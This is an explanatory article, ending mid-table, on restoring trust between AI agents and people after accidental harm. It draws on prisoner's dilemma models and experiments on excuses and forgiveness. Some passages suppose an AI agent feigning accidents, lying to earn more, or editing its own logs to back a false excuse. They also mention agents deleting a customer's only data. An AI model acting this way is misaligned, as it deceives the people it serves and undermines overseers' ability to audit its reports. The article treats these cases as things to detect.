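# Repairing trust between AI agents and people after accidental harm

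## How one accident can end cooperation

Trust repair is whatever a party says or does after a harm to restore the other side's trust or reliance. It can be an apology, a refund or a long run of good conduct. The subject now includes AI agents, which are software that acts on someone's behalf with some freedom in how it does the job. They may write and run code, send messages, spend money or deal with other agents. These agents sometimes harm people by accident. People's mistakes also damage agents' work, as when a user supplies the wrong file or blames an agent for a fault that lay elsewhere. Sometimes both parties are AI agents.

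The reaction to an accident may do far more harm than the accident itself. Two parties who would both gain from continuing to cooperate can end up punishing each other at length, or no longer working together, over an action that neither of them wanted.

### Trust and reliance

The most widely used definition of trust comes from research on workplaces. *An Integrative Model of Organizational Trust* (Mayer, Davis and Schoorman, 1995) defines it as a willingness "to be vulnerable to the actions of another party" because one expects that party to do something that matters, whether or not one can monitor or control them. Trust therefore differs from both cooperation and predictability. An employee may work smoothly with a colleague she doesn't trust if a powerful manager would punish the colleague for harming her. Employees can also predict how a boss will react if he always punishes people for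 bringing bad news, so they keep bad news from him.

Reliance is what a person does with an AI, such as following its advice or handing it a task. *Trust in automation* (Lee and See, 2004), a review of how people work with automated systems, treats trust as an attitude and reliance as a behaviour. Trust guides reliance but does not determine it. An operator may trust an automated controller but not use it, because there is no time to switch it on or because setting it up takes more effort than it saves.

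People can trust a machine too much or too little. The crew of the cruise ship Royal Majesty did not intervene for 24 hours while a malfunctioning navigation system let the ship drift off course and run aground, whereas some paper-mill operators rejected automated controllers that could have helped them. Lee and See call trust calibrated when it matches what the system can do, overtrust when it exceeds that, and distrust when it falls short.

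People deciding whether to trust a partner consider what Mayer and colleagues called ability, integrity and benevolence. Ability is competence in the relevant domain. Integrity is adherence to principles that the trusting person finds acceptable. Benevolence is how much the partner seems to want to do that person good. One accident can count against any of them. An agent that overwrites a customer's records after misreading an instruction looks incompetent. If it then reports the job as finished, its integrity is in doubt, and if its errors keep favouring the company that sells it, users will start to question its benevolence. People can judge software this way even if it has no motives because, as Lee and See note, they respond to technology socially.

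### The repeated prisoner's dilemma

Game theorists use a very simple model, the prisoner's dilemma, to study how cooperation breaks down. Two players each choose whether to cooperate or defect without seeing the other's choice. The table gives the usual payoffs in points, yours first.

| | Other player cooperates | Other player defects |
|---|---|---|
| **You cooperate** | 3, 3 | 0, 5 |
| **You defect** | 5, 0 | 1, 1 |

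You score more by defecting whether the other player cooperates (5 points instead of 3) or defects (1 instead of 0). The same is true for the other player, so both defect and get 1 point each when they could have had 3. Mutual cooperation also scores better than taking turns exploiting each other, since over two rounds it gives each player 6 points instead of 5.

Repeating the game changes the result, provided that nobody knows which round will be the last. *Direct reciprocity among humans* (Rossetti and Hilbe, 2023) explains why cooperation fails when the players do know. Neither player has a future to protect in the final round, so both defect. They then have no reason to cooperate in the round before, and the same reasoning applies to every earlier round. If there is always the same chance of another round, a player can give the other a reason to cooperate by answering defection with defection.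 For example, a player using a strategy called grim trigger cooperates until the other player first defects, then defects forever. Defecting against this player earns 5 points once and 1 point in each later round, while cooperating earns 3 points every round. Cooperating is at least as good whenever the chance of another round is one half or more.

Grim trigger deters deliberate cheating, but if one of two grim-trigger players defects by accident, both end up defecting for the rest of the game.

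Tit for tat looks far more forgiving. A player using it cooperates in the first round, then copies the other side's last move. It became famous through two tournaments that Szabó and Fáth describe in *Evolutionary games on graphs* (2007). Around 1980 the political scientist Robert Axelrod invited game theorists to submit computer programs that would play repeated prisoner's dilemmas, each 200 rounds long. Tit for tat, submitted by Anatol Rapoport, was the simplest of the fourteen entries and had the highest average score. It won again in the second tournament, whose entrants knew the results of the first.

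But its reputation came from games in which players always made the moves they intended and both sides saw those moves correctly. Two kinds of error can break these conditions. In an implementation error, a player means to cooperate but defects by accident, as when an agent sends a partner the wrong version of a contract. In a perception error, a player cooperates but the other sees a defection, as when an agent sends the right contract on time but a spam filter hides it from the partner. Game theorists call the implementation error a "trembling hand". Rossetti and Hilbe pair it with the "fuzzy mind" of a player who misremembers what happened, which has much the same effect as misperceiving it.

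### One mistake between two tit-for-tat players

Suppose A and B both play tit for tat, and in round 2 A defects by mistake.

| Round | A's move | B's move | A's points | B's points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Cooperate | Cooperate | 3 | 3 |
| 2 | Defect (mistake) | Cooperate | 5 | 0 |
| 3 | Cooperate | Defect | 0 | 5 |
| 4 | Defect | Cooperate | 5 | 0 |
| 5 | Cooperate | Defect | 0 | 5 |

In round 3, B copies A's mistaken defection from round 2, while A copies B's cooperation. In round 4 they swap. Neither makes another mistake, but the pattern repeats for as long as both keep copying each other's last move. Boerlijst, Nowak and Sigmund (1997), in *Equal Pay for all Prisoners / The Logic of Contrition*, call the result a "long vendetta". Each player now averages 2.5 points a round, so over the hundred rounds that begin with the mistake, each collects 250 points instead of 300.

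A perception error starts the same cycle of retaliation one round later. Both players cooperate in round 2, but B mistakes A's cooperation for defection and retaliates in round 3, so A retaliates in round 4. This cycle is harder to stop because each player's record shows the other defecting first, whereas after an implementation error A can know that it was at fault.

Alternation lasts until another mistake, which is as likely to lead to mutual defection as to restore mutual cooperation. Suppose the rule now requires A to cooperate and B to defect. If B cooperates by mistake, both have cooperated, and they keep cooperating. If A defects by mistake, both have defected, and they keep defecting for 1 point each per round. Only another mistake, this time an accidental cooperation, ends mutual defection, and it returns them to alternation. A mistake during mutual cooperation also leads to alternation.

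In a long enough game, then, the pair spends half its time alternating, a quarter in mutual cooperation and a quarter in mutual defection. The alternating half divides equally between rounds in which A exploits B and rounds in which B exploits A. All four outcomes in the payoff table therefore take up a quarter of the time each, and the average is

(3 + 0 + 5 + 1) / 4 = 2.25 points a round.

Two players who chose every move by tossing a coin would score exactly the same.

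Making mistakes rarer does not make two tit-for-tat players cooperate more often in the long run. Szabó and Fáth give a formula for how often players cooperate if each does so with probability *p* after the other cooperates and *q* after the other defects. In the long run, each cooperates in a fraction *q* / (1 − *p* + *q*) of rounds. Tit for tat with error rate *e* has *p* = 1 − *e* and *q* = *e*, so the fraction is *e* / (2*e*), or one half, however small *e* is.

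The error rate determines both how soon the first mistake occurs and how long the retaliation lasts. If each move goes wrong one time in a thousand, the first mistake comes after about 500 rounds on average, and about two-thirds of games as long as Axelrod's would have no mistakes. Yi, Baek and Choi (2016) traced the retaliation move by move in *Combination with anti-tit-for-tat remedies problems of tit-for-tat*. They found that a pair stays caught in such a loop for a time roughly equal to one divided by the error rate, so rarer mistakes lead to longer retaliation. The figure of 2.25 therefore describes a relationship with very many rounds. A short one may do much better or, after an early accident, settle near 2.5.

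In the standard game, both players move at once, but people and agents often take turns, as when one asks, the other delivers and the first pays. Neill (2001), in *Optimality Under Noise*, found that turn-taking makes tit for tat more fragile. If A defects by mistake, B copies the defection on the next turn, A copies B, and both keep defecting until one cooperates by mistake, which restores full cooperation. While they defect, each gets 1 point per round, whereas simultaneous players would average 2.5 after the same mistake. If errors are rare, the pair goes through long spells of mutual cooperation and mutual defection, averaging about 2 points each per round.

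Game theorists have proposed several remedies. Generous tit for tat lets some defections pass unpunished, and contrite tit for tat has the player at fault accept retaliation without striking back. Both have drawbacks. The basic case is still somewhat troubling for anyone designing an agent, because it shows that two well-meaning parties who each follow a sensible rule exactly can lose a quarter of the value of their relationship to accidental errors.

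### What the game leaves out

Rossetti and Hilbe compared the model's predictions with experiments on human subjects. They found that it accurately describes the situations in which people cooperate, but is poor at predicting which strategies they use when the game has no fixed end. The vendetta is therefore better treated as a mechanism to watch for than as a prediction of what people will do.

The standard game also assumes that the players share the same account of the past. *Don't Look Back in Anger*, a study of cooperation between parties with conflicting accounts, points out that formal theories of cooperation usually make this assumption. In many real disputes, each side believes the other owes the apology, so neither offers one. In *On Six Advances in Cooperation Theory*, Axelrod (2000) discusses other extensions of his two-person game, including non-simultaneous play, hostages that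 a player can offer to guarantee performance, and social networks.

Harm involving AI agents strains the model in four further places.

In the game, both players can hurt each other by the same amount, but outside it power is rarely equal. A user can switch an agent off, while the agent may have no means of retaliating, and in most uses should not have any. In other cases the person has less power. Someone whose benefits claim goes through an automated system can neither punish the system nor take the claim to a competitor. If cooperation resumes under either imbalance, that is little evidence of trust.

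Some harms are too large for later cooperation to make up. The victim of a defection in the game loses 3 points, which a later round can restore. If the victim's payoff were −1,000 instead of 0, it would take 334 rounds of mutual cooperation to bring the total back above zero. No number of rounds can make up for a death, and a business may not survive long enough to recover if an AI agent deletes its only database, a danger that the PocketOS deletion made concrete.

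The payoff table includes only two parties, but an accident may also harm someone outside the relationship. If an agent working for a company leaks a stranger's medical records, the company and the agent can return to full cooperation the same afternoon while the stranger is no better off.

Finally, copies of an AI share their faults. The calculation above treats each mistake as an independent accident that doesn't help predict the next move. But a thousand copies of one model may all fail in the same way when given the same kind of input. Forgiving the first failure as bad luck would then be a mistake, because the cause remains, both in that copy and in other people's. Sharing also helps with repair, since a single correction can reach every copy.

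### What counts as repair

"Repair" can mean that people express trust in the agent again, such as by accepting its apology or giving it a higher score on a questionnaire. It can also mean that they rely on the agent again. A third meaning is warranted reliance, where people depend on the agent about as much as its present reliability justifies.

Forgiveness, trust and renewed cooperation can easily occur without one another. A customer may tell a chatbot that she forgives it and then do the job herself. An employee may go back to an AI tool he distrusts because his employer offers nothing else. In the prisoner's dilemma, only the moves affect the score, so the relationship counts as repaired once both players are cooperating again, whatever they think of each other.

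Reliance is dangerous when it isn't warranted. If a well-worded apology brings users back while the fault remains, the repair has worked by the first two measures, but the accident can happen again. Users under pressure may not notice the fault. *Trust and Calibration in AI-Mediated Decision Support Under Conditions of Risk* describes automation bias, in which people defer to a system's output even when evidence against it is available. The opposite failure is less noticeable. The developer fixes the fault, but the users never return and lose a tool that would now serve them well.

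After an accident, the people and agents involved make several decisions in a rough order. Someone must first judge whether the harm was accidental. An agent that was harmed must then decide how much to forgive, and an agent at fault must decide how much loss to accept. The agent at fault, or the people responsible for it, must also report what happened, word an apology and decide whether to add compensation. Only later conduct can show whether the apology meant anything, and the other party must use the record of that conduct to decide how far to rely on the agent again.

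## Judging whether a harm was an accident

A harmed party usually knows what happened before it knows why. If an AI agent cancels a customer's order, the cancellation alone does not show whether the agent misread a message or followed a company's instruction to drop unprofitable customers. An agent that receives the wrong file from a user faces the same uncertainty. Treating an accident as deliberate can start a cycle of retaliation like the one that traps two tit-for-tat players, but excusing deliberate harm invites more of it.

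The evidence comes from the other party's conduct before and after the harm, any direct view of that party's intentions, and its own account of them.

### Past conduct

Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability given new evidence, shows how much a partner's record helps in judging whether a harm was an accident. Suppose that 95 of every 100 partners are cooperators, who always mean to cooperate but do harm by mistake in 5% of rounds. The other 5 are exploiters, who do harm on purpose in 50% of rounds.

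A new partner does harm in the first round. On average, 4.75 of the 95 cooperators and 2.5 of the 5 exploiters would do harm in that round, so the chance that this partner is a cooperator is 4.75 / (4.75 + 2.5), or 0.66. Since cooperators in this example do harm only by accident and exploiters only on purpose, 0.66 is also the chance that the harm was an accident.

The odds start at 19 to 1 in favour of a cooperator. Each harm divides them by 10, because exploiters do harm ten times as often as cooperators. Each cooperative round multiplies them by 1.9, because cooperators cooperate 95% of the time and exploiters 50%.

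| What the partner has done | Odds of a cooperator | Chance of a cooperator |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing yet | 19 to 1 | 0.95 |
| One harm | 1.9 to 1 | 0.66 |
| Two harms in a row | 0.19 to 1 | 0.16 |
| One harm, then five cooperative rounds | 47 to 1 | 0.98 |

Four cooperative rounds are enough to outweigh one harm, and after five the partner looks slightly better than a stranger. Much of the best evidence about whether a harm was an accident therefore comes from what the partner does afterward, and a victim who retaliates at once may never see it.

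These figures depend heavily on how many of the partners are exploiters. If half of them were, a partner who caused harm in the first round would have only a 0.09 chance of being a cooperator. An agent that trades with strangers on an open market has reason to be more suspicious than one that works with the same accounts department every week.

The example also assumes that partners never change. After a new partner has cooperated for 20 rounds, it would take seven harms in a row to bring the probability that it is a cooperator below 50%. That is far too slow if the partner has a new owner, has received a software update, or behaved well only until it was trusted with something valuable.

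Software faults tend to recur until someone fixes them. If a cooperator that has just erred will err again half the time, a second harm is as likely from a cooperator as from an exploiter, so the chance that the agent is a cooperator stays at 0.66 instead of falling to 0.16. A run of identical failures may be weak evidence about an agent's intentions, but it's a very good reason to stop using the agent until someone has found the fault.

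An agent that correctly estimates the probability that a harm was accidental must still decide how to respond. Patra, Sengupta and colleagues (2023), in *Inferring to C or not to C*, modelled Bayesian players, who keep revising a belief about their partner over many rounds, against players who react only to the last round. Bayesian players who were less generous than their belief about the partner outperformed more of these opponents. More generous ones did better when the benefit of mutual cooperation was high compared with its cost. Kleiman-Weiner, Vientós and colleagues (2025), in *Evolving general cooperation with a Bayesian theory of mind*, developed the Bayesian Reciprocator, a player that tries to infer what others have in mind, which tit for tat cannot do.

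### Telling noise from a change of policy

When a partner that has long cooperated does harm, it may have done so by accident or because it changed its policy. *Is it Accidental or Intentional?* (Au and Nau, 2006) describes a program for the repeated prisoner's dilemma that tries to tell the two apart.

1. The program starts by assuming that the other player uses tit for tat. It has one rule for each of the four possible outcomes of the previous round, and each rule predicts the other player's next move.
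2. It then learns from what the other player does. If the other player has made the same move the last few times that a particular outcome came up, the program adopts a fixed rule, such as "after we both cooperate, it cooperates". Au and Nau illustrate this with a threshold of three times. Where the moves vary, the program estimates a probability of cooperation instead, giving recent rounds more weight.
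3. When a move breaks a fixed rule, the program keeps the rule and starts counting violations. It goes on playing as if the rule still held.
4. If the other player obeys the rule the next time it applies, the program resets the count to zero and treats the violation as noise.
5. If the count exceeds a limit, the program treats the change as real. The limit was 4 in the most successful version, so it took a fifth violation with no obedient move in between. The program then learns a new set of rules from scratch, using the old ones only until the evidence contradicts them.

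The program chooses its move by working out what would score best over the next 60 rounds if the other player kept to the current rules.

Suppose the partner plays tit for tat and defects by accident after a long run of mutual cooperation. The program still cooperates in the next round, and so does the partner, which copies the program's last move. Both have now cooperated, so the rule applies again, and the partner's next cooperation clears the count. The program loses 3 points from the accident, but the two don't keep retaliating against each other. Tolerating a single defection also helps when the program itself defects by accident, because the program treats the partner's single retaliation as noise too.

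A limit of 4 makes sense for the games Au and Nau wrote the program for, which last 200 rounds and in which one move in ten goes wrong. They calculate that such a game has an 84% chance of containing errors in two consecutive rounds, and a 16% chance of three in a row. Patience also loses few points. With the usual payoffs, cooperating with a player who has turned to constant defection earns 0 points a round instead of 1, so five rounds lose 5 points. Falling into mutual defection with a partner who would have cooperated loses 2 points in every remaining round.

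Au and Nau entered the program in a 2005 tournament with 165 entries. Its best version came third, averaging 408.0 points a game. The two programs that finished higher each had 19 helpers that deliberately gave them points, and their averages fall to 379.9 and 351.7 when the helpers' scores are included. Tit for tat came 33rd with 388.2.

The program's margin over tit for tat was only about 5%, but it reached mutual cooperation more often. Excluding the teams with helpers, it did so in 54% of rounds, compared with 33% for tit for tat. Tit for two tats, a more lenient strategy that retaliates only after two defections in a row, did just as well, at 55%. But other players exploited it in 20% of rounds, compared with 15% for Au and Nau's program. Another of Au and Nau's entries, which also learned about its opponents but had no noise detection, finished around 30th in three of the tournament's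 five runs and around 70th in the other two.

Nine versions of the program took part and most cooperated with one another, which probably raised all their scores. The method also needs partners that behave consistently. Au and Nau point out that such partners are common in these tournaments, where many strategies follow fixed rules. A language-model agent may respond differently to the same message on different days, so fixed rules describing its behaviour would be harder to learn, and more of its ordinary behaviour would look like noise.

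### When intentions are visible

Judging by conduct whether a harm was an accident takes several rounds, and the victim may lose more in each one. If the victim could see directly what the other party meant to do, they would know at once. In *It's the thought that counts*, Rand, Fudenberg and Dreber (2015) tested whether people would use this information.

At a Harvard laboratory, 338 people played repeated prisoner's dilemmas for money. After each round there was a 7/8 chance of another. A player who cooperated lost 2 points, and the partner gained either 3 or 8, depending on the session. In most sessions the computer reversed each chosen move with a probability of 1/8. Some players saw both their partner's chosen move and the move the computer carried out, while others saw only the move carried out. A third group played without errors. The table shows how often people cooperated in the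 last four games of a session.

| Benefit to the partner | Errors, intentions hidden | Errors, intentions visible | No errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 points | 32% | 60% | 49% |
| 8 points | 59% | 75% | 78% |

Showing players their partners' intentions restored cooperation to roughly the level of a game without accidents. When a partner's intention and actual move differed, 82% of players' next moves matched the intention.

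The gain was largest where cooperation was hardest to sustain. With a benefit of 3 points and hidden intentions, the only equilibrium is for both players to always defect. In an equilibrium, neither player can gain by changing strategy alone. Cooperation fails because players cannot punish deliberate defection enough to deter it without also punishing too many accidents. Once they can see intentions, they can punish only deliberate defections, and cooperation becomes an equilibrium again.

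Some players did respond to outcomes. With the smaller benefit, an estimated 15% were punitive, holding even accidental defections against their partner. Rand and colleagues suggest that these players may have disliked falling behind, or may have worried that the partner would start defecting for fear of being misunderstood. With the larger benefit, about 19% were tolerant and forgave a partner who had tried to defect but cooperated by accident. When intentions were hidden, players tended to look further into the past, and some of their leniency seems to come from trying to work out what a partner meant.

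The comparison is weaker because the researchers did not assign people at random to hidden or visible intentions. All the sessions with hidden intentions came from an earlier experiment. However, the researchers recruited everyone in the same way at the same laboratory, and the differences in overall cooperation are large.

In a follow-up with 96 people online, Rand and colleagues described the same risk in two ways. One group read that the computer might change a player's choice. The other read that the player had picked an option with a 7/8 chance of the good result and a 1/8 chance of the bad one. On a scale from 1 to 7, the first group rated how intentional a bad result was at 2.27 on average, and the second at 3.33. People may therefore see an error as less intentional when a vendor calls it a malfunction than when the vendor admits to having sold a system that fails one time in eight,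 even if both descriptions fit the same product.

### What "intention" can mean for an AI agent

In the experiment, a player's intention was the button they pressed before the computer interfered. An AI agent's intention has no such clear marker. Suppose a company tells an agent to free up space on a server, and the agent deletes a folder that turns out to hold the only copy of a customer's photographs. Whether the agent did this intentionally depends on what one looks at.

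The agent's instructions can help show whether a harm was deliberate. Here nobody asked the agent to destroy anything of value. If the company had told it to wipe the files of customers who were late with their payments, the harm would have been deliberate even if the agent didn't know what the files were. Instructions are evidence about the people behind the agent, whom the victim often most needs to judge.

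An investigator can also look at the plan in the agent's log, which may record commands, their results and some written reasoning. Suppose the log shows that the agent took the folder for a spare backup. It meant to delete the folder but not to destroy the only copy. The investigator therefore needs to know what information the agent had as well as what it set out to do. Commands and their results are better evidence than the written reasoning, which may leave out what led to the action.

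The last consideration is the agent's trained tendency, or how it usually behaves in situations like this one. Engineers can estimate this by restoring the situation and running the agent again a hundred times, which is impossible with people. If the agent deletes an unchecked folder in 2 runs, the loss was something like a slip, but if it does so in 60, the loss was the predictable result of how the agent works, even though no instruction or log entry shows any wish to harm. In that case, telling the next customer that the loss was an accident would be misleading.

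An agent may have harmless instructions and a harmless plan but still have a tendency that will hurt someone else later. Whether the company deserves blame depends mostly on the instructions and on what it knew about the tendency. The tendency matters more when deciding whether to give the agent access to another server.

A customer harmed by an AI agent can rarely see the evidence of whether the harm was an accident. The company holds the agent's instructions and logs, and only the company or the developer can rerun the agent under the same conditions. An agent harmed by a person has even less evidence, since nobody can rerun the person. In both cases the victim usually has to rely on what the other side says.

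### When players state their intentions

Saying "I didn't mean to" takes almost no effort, so game theorists class it as cheap talk, but people can still believe it. Au and Nau retell a British officer's story from the First World War. British and German soldiers were standing on their parapets when a salvo of shells arrived. Both sides took cover, and the British began to swear at the Germans. A German soldier then climbed up and shouted that his side was very sorry and hoped no one was hurt, and that the Prussian artillery was to blame. Au and Nau argue that the British believed him because the apology fitted how the German infantry had behaved until then.

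Words lose this power if too many people misuse them. *Communication and Common Interest* (2013) describes how people have no reason to listen when lying is common, and once nobody listens, no one has a reason to talk.

*I'm just a soul whose intentions are good* (Arechar, Dreber and colleagues, 2017) measured how far cheap talk helps when accidents happen. The 312 participants, recruited at the University of Nottingham, played with the same chance of another round (7/8), error rate (1/8) and cost of cooperating (2 points) as in the Harvard study. Cooperating gave the partner 3 points in the low-return game and 4 in the high-return game. Players never saw their partner's intended move, but in half of the sessions each player had to send a message with every move, stating which move they had chosen. The computer sometimes reversed the move but always delivered the message correctly. A player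 whose cooperation came out as a defection could therefore send an honest excuse with it, but a player who had defected on purpose could send the same message.

| | Without messages | With messages |
|---|---|---|
| High return, first round | 47% | 60% |
| High return, all rounds | 33% | 44% |
| Low return, first round | 39% | 28% |
| Low return, all rounds | 25% | 21% |

The table shows how often players meant to cooperate. There is reasonably good evidence that messages raised cooperation in the high-return game. The evidence that they lowered it in the low-return game is weaker, since the fall in first-round cooperation was only marginally significant (p = 0.063) and the overall fall from 25% to 21% could well be chance, but messages clearly did not help there. In the Harvard study, at the same stakes, cooperation was 28 percentage points higher when players could see intentions than when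 they could not.

Most messages were honest, with 78% matching the chosen move in the high-return game and 68% in the low-return game. But more than nine in ten players lied at least once, almost always by defecting while claiming to have cooperated.

Arechar and colleagues tentatively explain the difference between the two games. When the return is high, players can gain from cooperating as long as enough others do, and mostly honest messages give them the confidence to try. When the return is low, players have too little selfish reason to cooperate, so a partner's claim to have meant well is not very believable. Such claims may even have made people more suspicious. If this is right, a victim weighing an excuse should ask what the other party would gain from continuing the relationship. A supplier's agent that expects years of orders has more reason to be truthful about a late delivery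 than one making its last sale.

Players did pay attention to the messages, giving considerable credit to a first excuse from a partner with a good record but very little to a second excuse in a row. Suppose a partner in the high-return game had cooperated two rounds ago and said so, then defected in the last round. If the partner claimed to have cooperated in that last round, players cooperated 52% of the time, compared with 29% if the partner admitted defecting. But if the partner had also defected two rounds ago and claimed to have cooperated then too, the figure fell from 52% to 16%. The low-return game had the same pattern at lower levels, with a fall from 31% to 7%.

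Software agents pose a further problem because their messages and their choice of actions may come from separate processes. *Cooperating with machines* (2018), which describes an algorithm that exchanges cheap talk with people, argues that these messages should be connected to actual behaviour. An agent that produces a plausible excuse after every failure, regardless of the cause, gives its users no information about what went wrong, even if it does not aim to deceive them.

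### Feigned accidents

Most messages in the Nottingham experiment were honest, but most excuses for defecting were false. Only 24% of the defections that came with a claim to have cooperated were real accidents in the high-return game, and only 8% were in the low-return game.

In the high-return game, false excuses outnumbered true ones by more than three to one, because honest players rarely needed an excuse. Players chose to cooperate and said so in 44% of moves. The computer reversed one in eight of these, so real accidents made up about 5.5% of all moves. In roughly another 22%, players chose to defect but claimed to have cooperated. Seven in eight of these came out as defections, or about 19% of all moves. The excuse was still some evidence of an accident. By the same arithmetic, only about a tenth of all defections were accidents, so a claim to have meant well more than doubled the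 chance that a defection was accidental.

Players could also gain by pretending that their defections were accidents. In the low-return game, players who seemed always to defect while claiming to cooperate earned an average of 0.39 points a round, more than those using any other strategy that Arechar and colleagues identified. Players who defected openly earned 0.26. In the high-return game the liars earned 0.99, slightly more than the honest cooperators they played alongside, although in simulations the honest cooperators did slightly better in the long run. An estimated 20% of players used this strategy in the low-return game and only 6% in the high-return game. Arechar and colleagues suggest that people may find lying unpleasant, or may not have learned that it earns more. An AI agent trained only to maximise its score need not share that reluctance, and would have far more practice.

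If a victim accepts every excuse, a partner can defect in every round and apologise each time, earning 5 points a round under the standard Prisoner's Dilemma payoffs while the victim earns nothing. In *The Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma*, Akin (2013) calls a plan good if it always answers mutual cooperation with cooperation, and if the partner can average at least as much as mutual cooperation pays only when both players receive exactly that amount. Accepting every excuse fails the second condition, because the partner can earn more than mutual cooperation pays while the victim earns less.

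The victim can instead compare the number of claimed accidents with the number expected. If honest partners err in 5% of rounds, a hundred rounds should contain about five accidents. Suppose the victim accepts ten excuses per hundred rounds and becomes suspicious at the eleventh. It will wrongly suspect about 1% of honest partners and quickly catch anyone who defects half the time. However, an exploiter who defects in only 10% of rounds will escape suspicion in 58% of cases. Such an exploiter gains little from each defection, but an agent dealing with thousands of customers could gain a lot this way without any one customer having enough evidence to notice. Customers or a regulator could detect the exploitation by pooling the customers' records.

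Another clue is whom the errors favour. If a billing agent's mistakes were equally likely to favour the seller or the buyer, the chance of ten in a row favouring the seller would be 1 in 1,024. Such a record does not prove deceit, since some accidental faults, such as a discount code that fails to load, always favour the seller. But the seller profits from leaving the fault alone, and should have to explain why it has not been fixed.

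Logs can sometimes show whether a particular harm was an accident. If an agent meant to do one thing and something else happened, the command it gave should differ from the result. For example, a payment agent might say that it ordered a transfer on Monday and the bank's system rejected it. If that is true, the order and the rejection will both be on record. The bank's log is better evidence than the agent's, because an agent that can edit its own log can fake entries to support its excuse. For the same reason, an entry written before the harm is better evidence than an explanation written after the complaint.

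Some cases will remain undecided. In *Maintaining Cooperation in Noisy Environments*, Au and Nau (2006) consider agents that can exchange messages about their errors. They believe no protocol can guarantee to identify which action went wrong if the agents cannot completely trust each other. An outside record reduces the uncertainty, but if there is none, the victim has to decide how to respond while still unsure whether the harm was an accident.

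## When the AI has been harmed: how much to forgive

A victim who is unsure why a harm happened has options between always retaliating and never retaliating. Game theorists call two of these leniency and forgiveness. Leniency means not retaliating for a first harm, and forgiveness means returning to cooperation after retaliating.

Suppose an AI agent buys parts for a company, and a supplier sends too few. Retaliation, which in a game means defecting, would be milder here, such as holding back the next order or refusing to pay in advance.

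### The limit on generosity

A player using generous tit for tat always cooperates after its partner cooperates, and cooperates with probability *q* after its partner defects. If *q* is 0, this is plain tit for tat, and if *q* is 1, the player always cooperates. A higher *q* ends accidental conflicts sooner, so the victim wants the highest *q* that doesn't make defection profitable.

*Partners and rivals in direct reciprocity* (Hilbe, Chatterjee and Nowak, 2018) gives a formula for the limit on forgiveness when there is always another round and nobody makes mistakes. With the usual payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0, a partner who defects once earns 5 points instead of 3, a gain of 2. If the victim retaliates in the next round while the partner cooperates, the partner earns 0 instead of 3. A victim who forgives with probability *q* retaliates with probability 1 − *q*, so the partner's expected loss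 is 3(1 − *q*). This loss is at least as large as the gain when *q* is no more than one-third.

A partner might also defect in every round. It would earn 5 points when the victim forgives and 1 when the victim retaliates, or 1 + 4*q* on average. That is less than the 3 points for mutual cooperation as long as *q* is under one-half, so the first condition is stricter. When *q* is exactly one-third, a partner neither gains nor loses by defecting occasionally.

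Now suppose that A and B both use *q* = 1/3 and A defects by mistake. B retaliates with probability 2/3. If B does, A answers that defection with probability 2/3, and so on. The expected number of further defections is

2/3 + 4/9 + 8/27 + … = 2.

Each round in which only one player defects gives the pair 5 points in total instead of 6, so the accident and its consequences lose them 3 points on average. By Szabó and Fáth's formula, two generous players cooperate in about 97% of rounds if one move in a hundred goes wrong, and in 99.7% if one in a thousand does. Two tit for tat players cooperate in half of all rounds in either case.

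Most relationships may end at any time, and the threat of retaliation is weaker when moves can go wrong. Suppose that cooperating lowers a player's payoff by *c* and raises the other player's by *b*. To include both effects, suppose also that each round is followed by another with probability *w*, and that each move is reversed with probability *e*. A partner deciding whether to defect against generous tit for tat can reason as follows.

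1. Choosing to defect raises the chance of an actual defection from *e* to 1 − *e*, a difference of 1 − 2*e*. The average saving is therefore (1 − 2*e*)*c*.
2. The victim becomes more likely to see a defection by the same amount, and decides to retaliate against a defection with probability 1 − *q*.
3. The victim's move can go wrong too, so a decision to retaliate lowers the chance that the victim actually cooperates by only 1 − 2*e*.
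4. The next round happens with probability *w*, so the partner's expected loss is *w*(1 − 2*e*)²(1 − *q*)*b*.

Later rounds don't enter the calculation, because generous tit for tat looks only at the partner's last move. Cooperation is worthwhile if the loss is at least as large as the saving, which means

*q* ≤ 1 − *c* / ((1 − 2*e*)*wb*).

The table gives the limit when *w* is 7/8 and *e* is 1/8. The last column shows the average number of further defections one accident would cause between two players at the limit if they made no other mistakes.

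| Benefit divided by cost | Largest share of defections to forgive | Further defections after one accident |
|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | None possible | – |
| 2 | 0.24 | 2.0 |
| 2.5 | 0.39 | 1.1 |
| 4 | 0.62 | 0.5 |

At a ratio of 1.5, a selfish partner will defect whatever *q* is, because even retaliating against every defection is too weak a threat. The ratio would have to be slightly over 1.52 for tit for tat to deter anyone. A victim can therefore forgive much more without encouraging defection in a valuable relationship than in one that is barely worth keeping.

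More frequent accidents make forgiveness more useful, but under the formula they also lower the limit on how much a victim can forgive. At a ratio of 2, halving the error rate to 1/16 would raise that limit from 0.24 to 0.35. *Uncertainty and the Evolution of Cooperation* similarly concludes, for a wider range of strategies, that players who cannot monitor each other perfectly face a sharp trade-off between being cooperative and being hard to exploit.

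An agent designer would have to estimate these quantities, and the limit is sensitive to *w*, the chance of another round. If *w* were 0.7 instead of 7/8, the limit at a ratio of 2 would fall from 0.24 to less than 0.05. An agent that treats a customer's last order as one of many will therefore forgive too much.

### Waiting for a second harm, or punishing briefly

Generous tit for tat forgives defections at random, whereas tit for two tats forgives every isolated defection. If two players use tit for two tats, a single accident has no consequences beyond the first loss. According to Hilbe and colleagues, tit for two tats would have won Axelrod's first tournament if anyone had entered it.

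Its weakness is that a partner can predict which defections will go unpunished. A partner that defects every other round earns 5 and 3 points alternately, averaging 4, while the victim averages 1.5. Against generous tit for tat with *q* = 1/3, the same partner would average 3, the same as it would earn by cooperating every round.

Limited retaliation punishes every defection, but only for a limited time. *Cooperation, Retaliation and Forgiveness in Revision Games* (Hao, Shi and colleagues, 2021) studies it in games where players can revise their actions until a deadline and only the final actions count. If either player departs from an agreed plan, both defect for a set fraction of the remaining time, then return to the plan regardless of what happened during the punishment. With ten days left and a fraction of one-fifth, the punishment would last two days. In an ordinary repeated game, both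 players would instead defect for a fixed number of rounds.

The next table compares the rules using the usual payoffs, assuming only one accident. Limited retaliation here lasts two rounds. The last two columns show what a partner earns per round in the long run, compared with 3 points for cooperating.

| Victim's rule | Points the pair loses after one accident | Partner always defects | Partner defects every other round |
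|---|---|---|---|
| Tit for tat | 1 per round until another mistake | 1 | 2.5 |
| Generous tit for tat, *q* = 1/3 | 3 on average | 2.33 | 3 |
| Tit for two tats | 1 | 1 | 4 |
| Limited retaliation | 9 | 2.33 | 2.25 |

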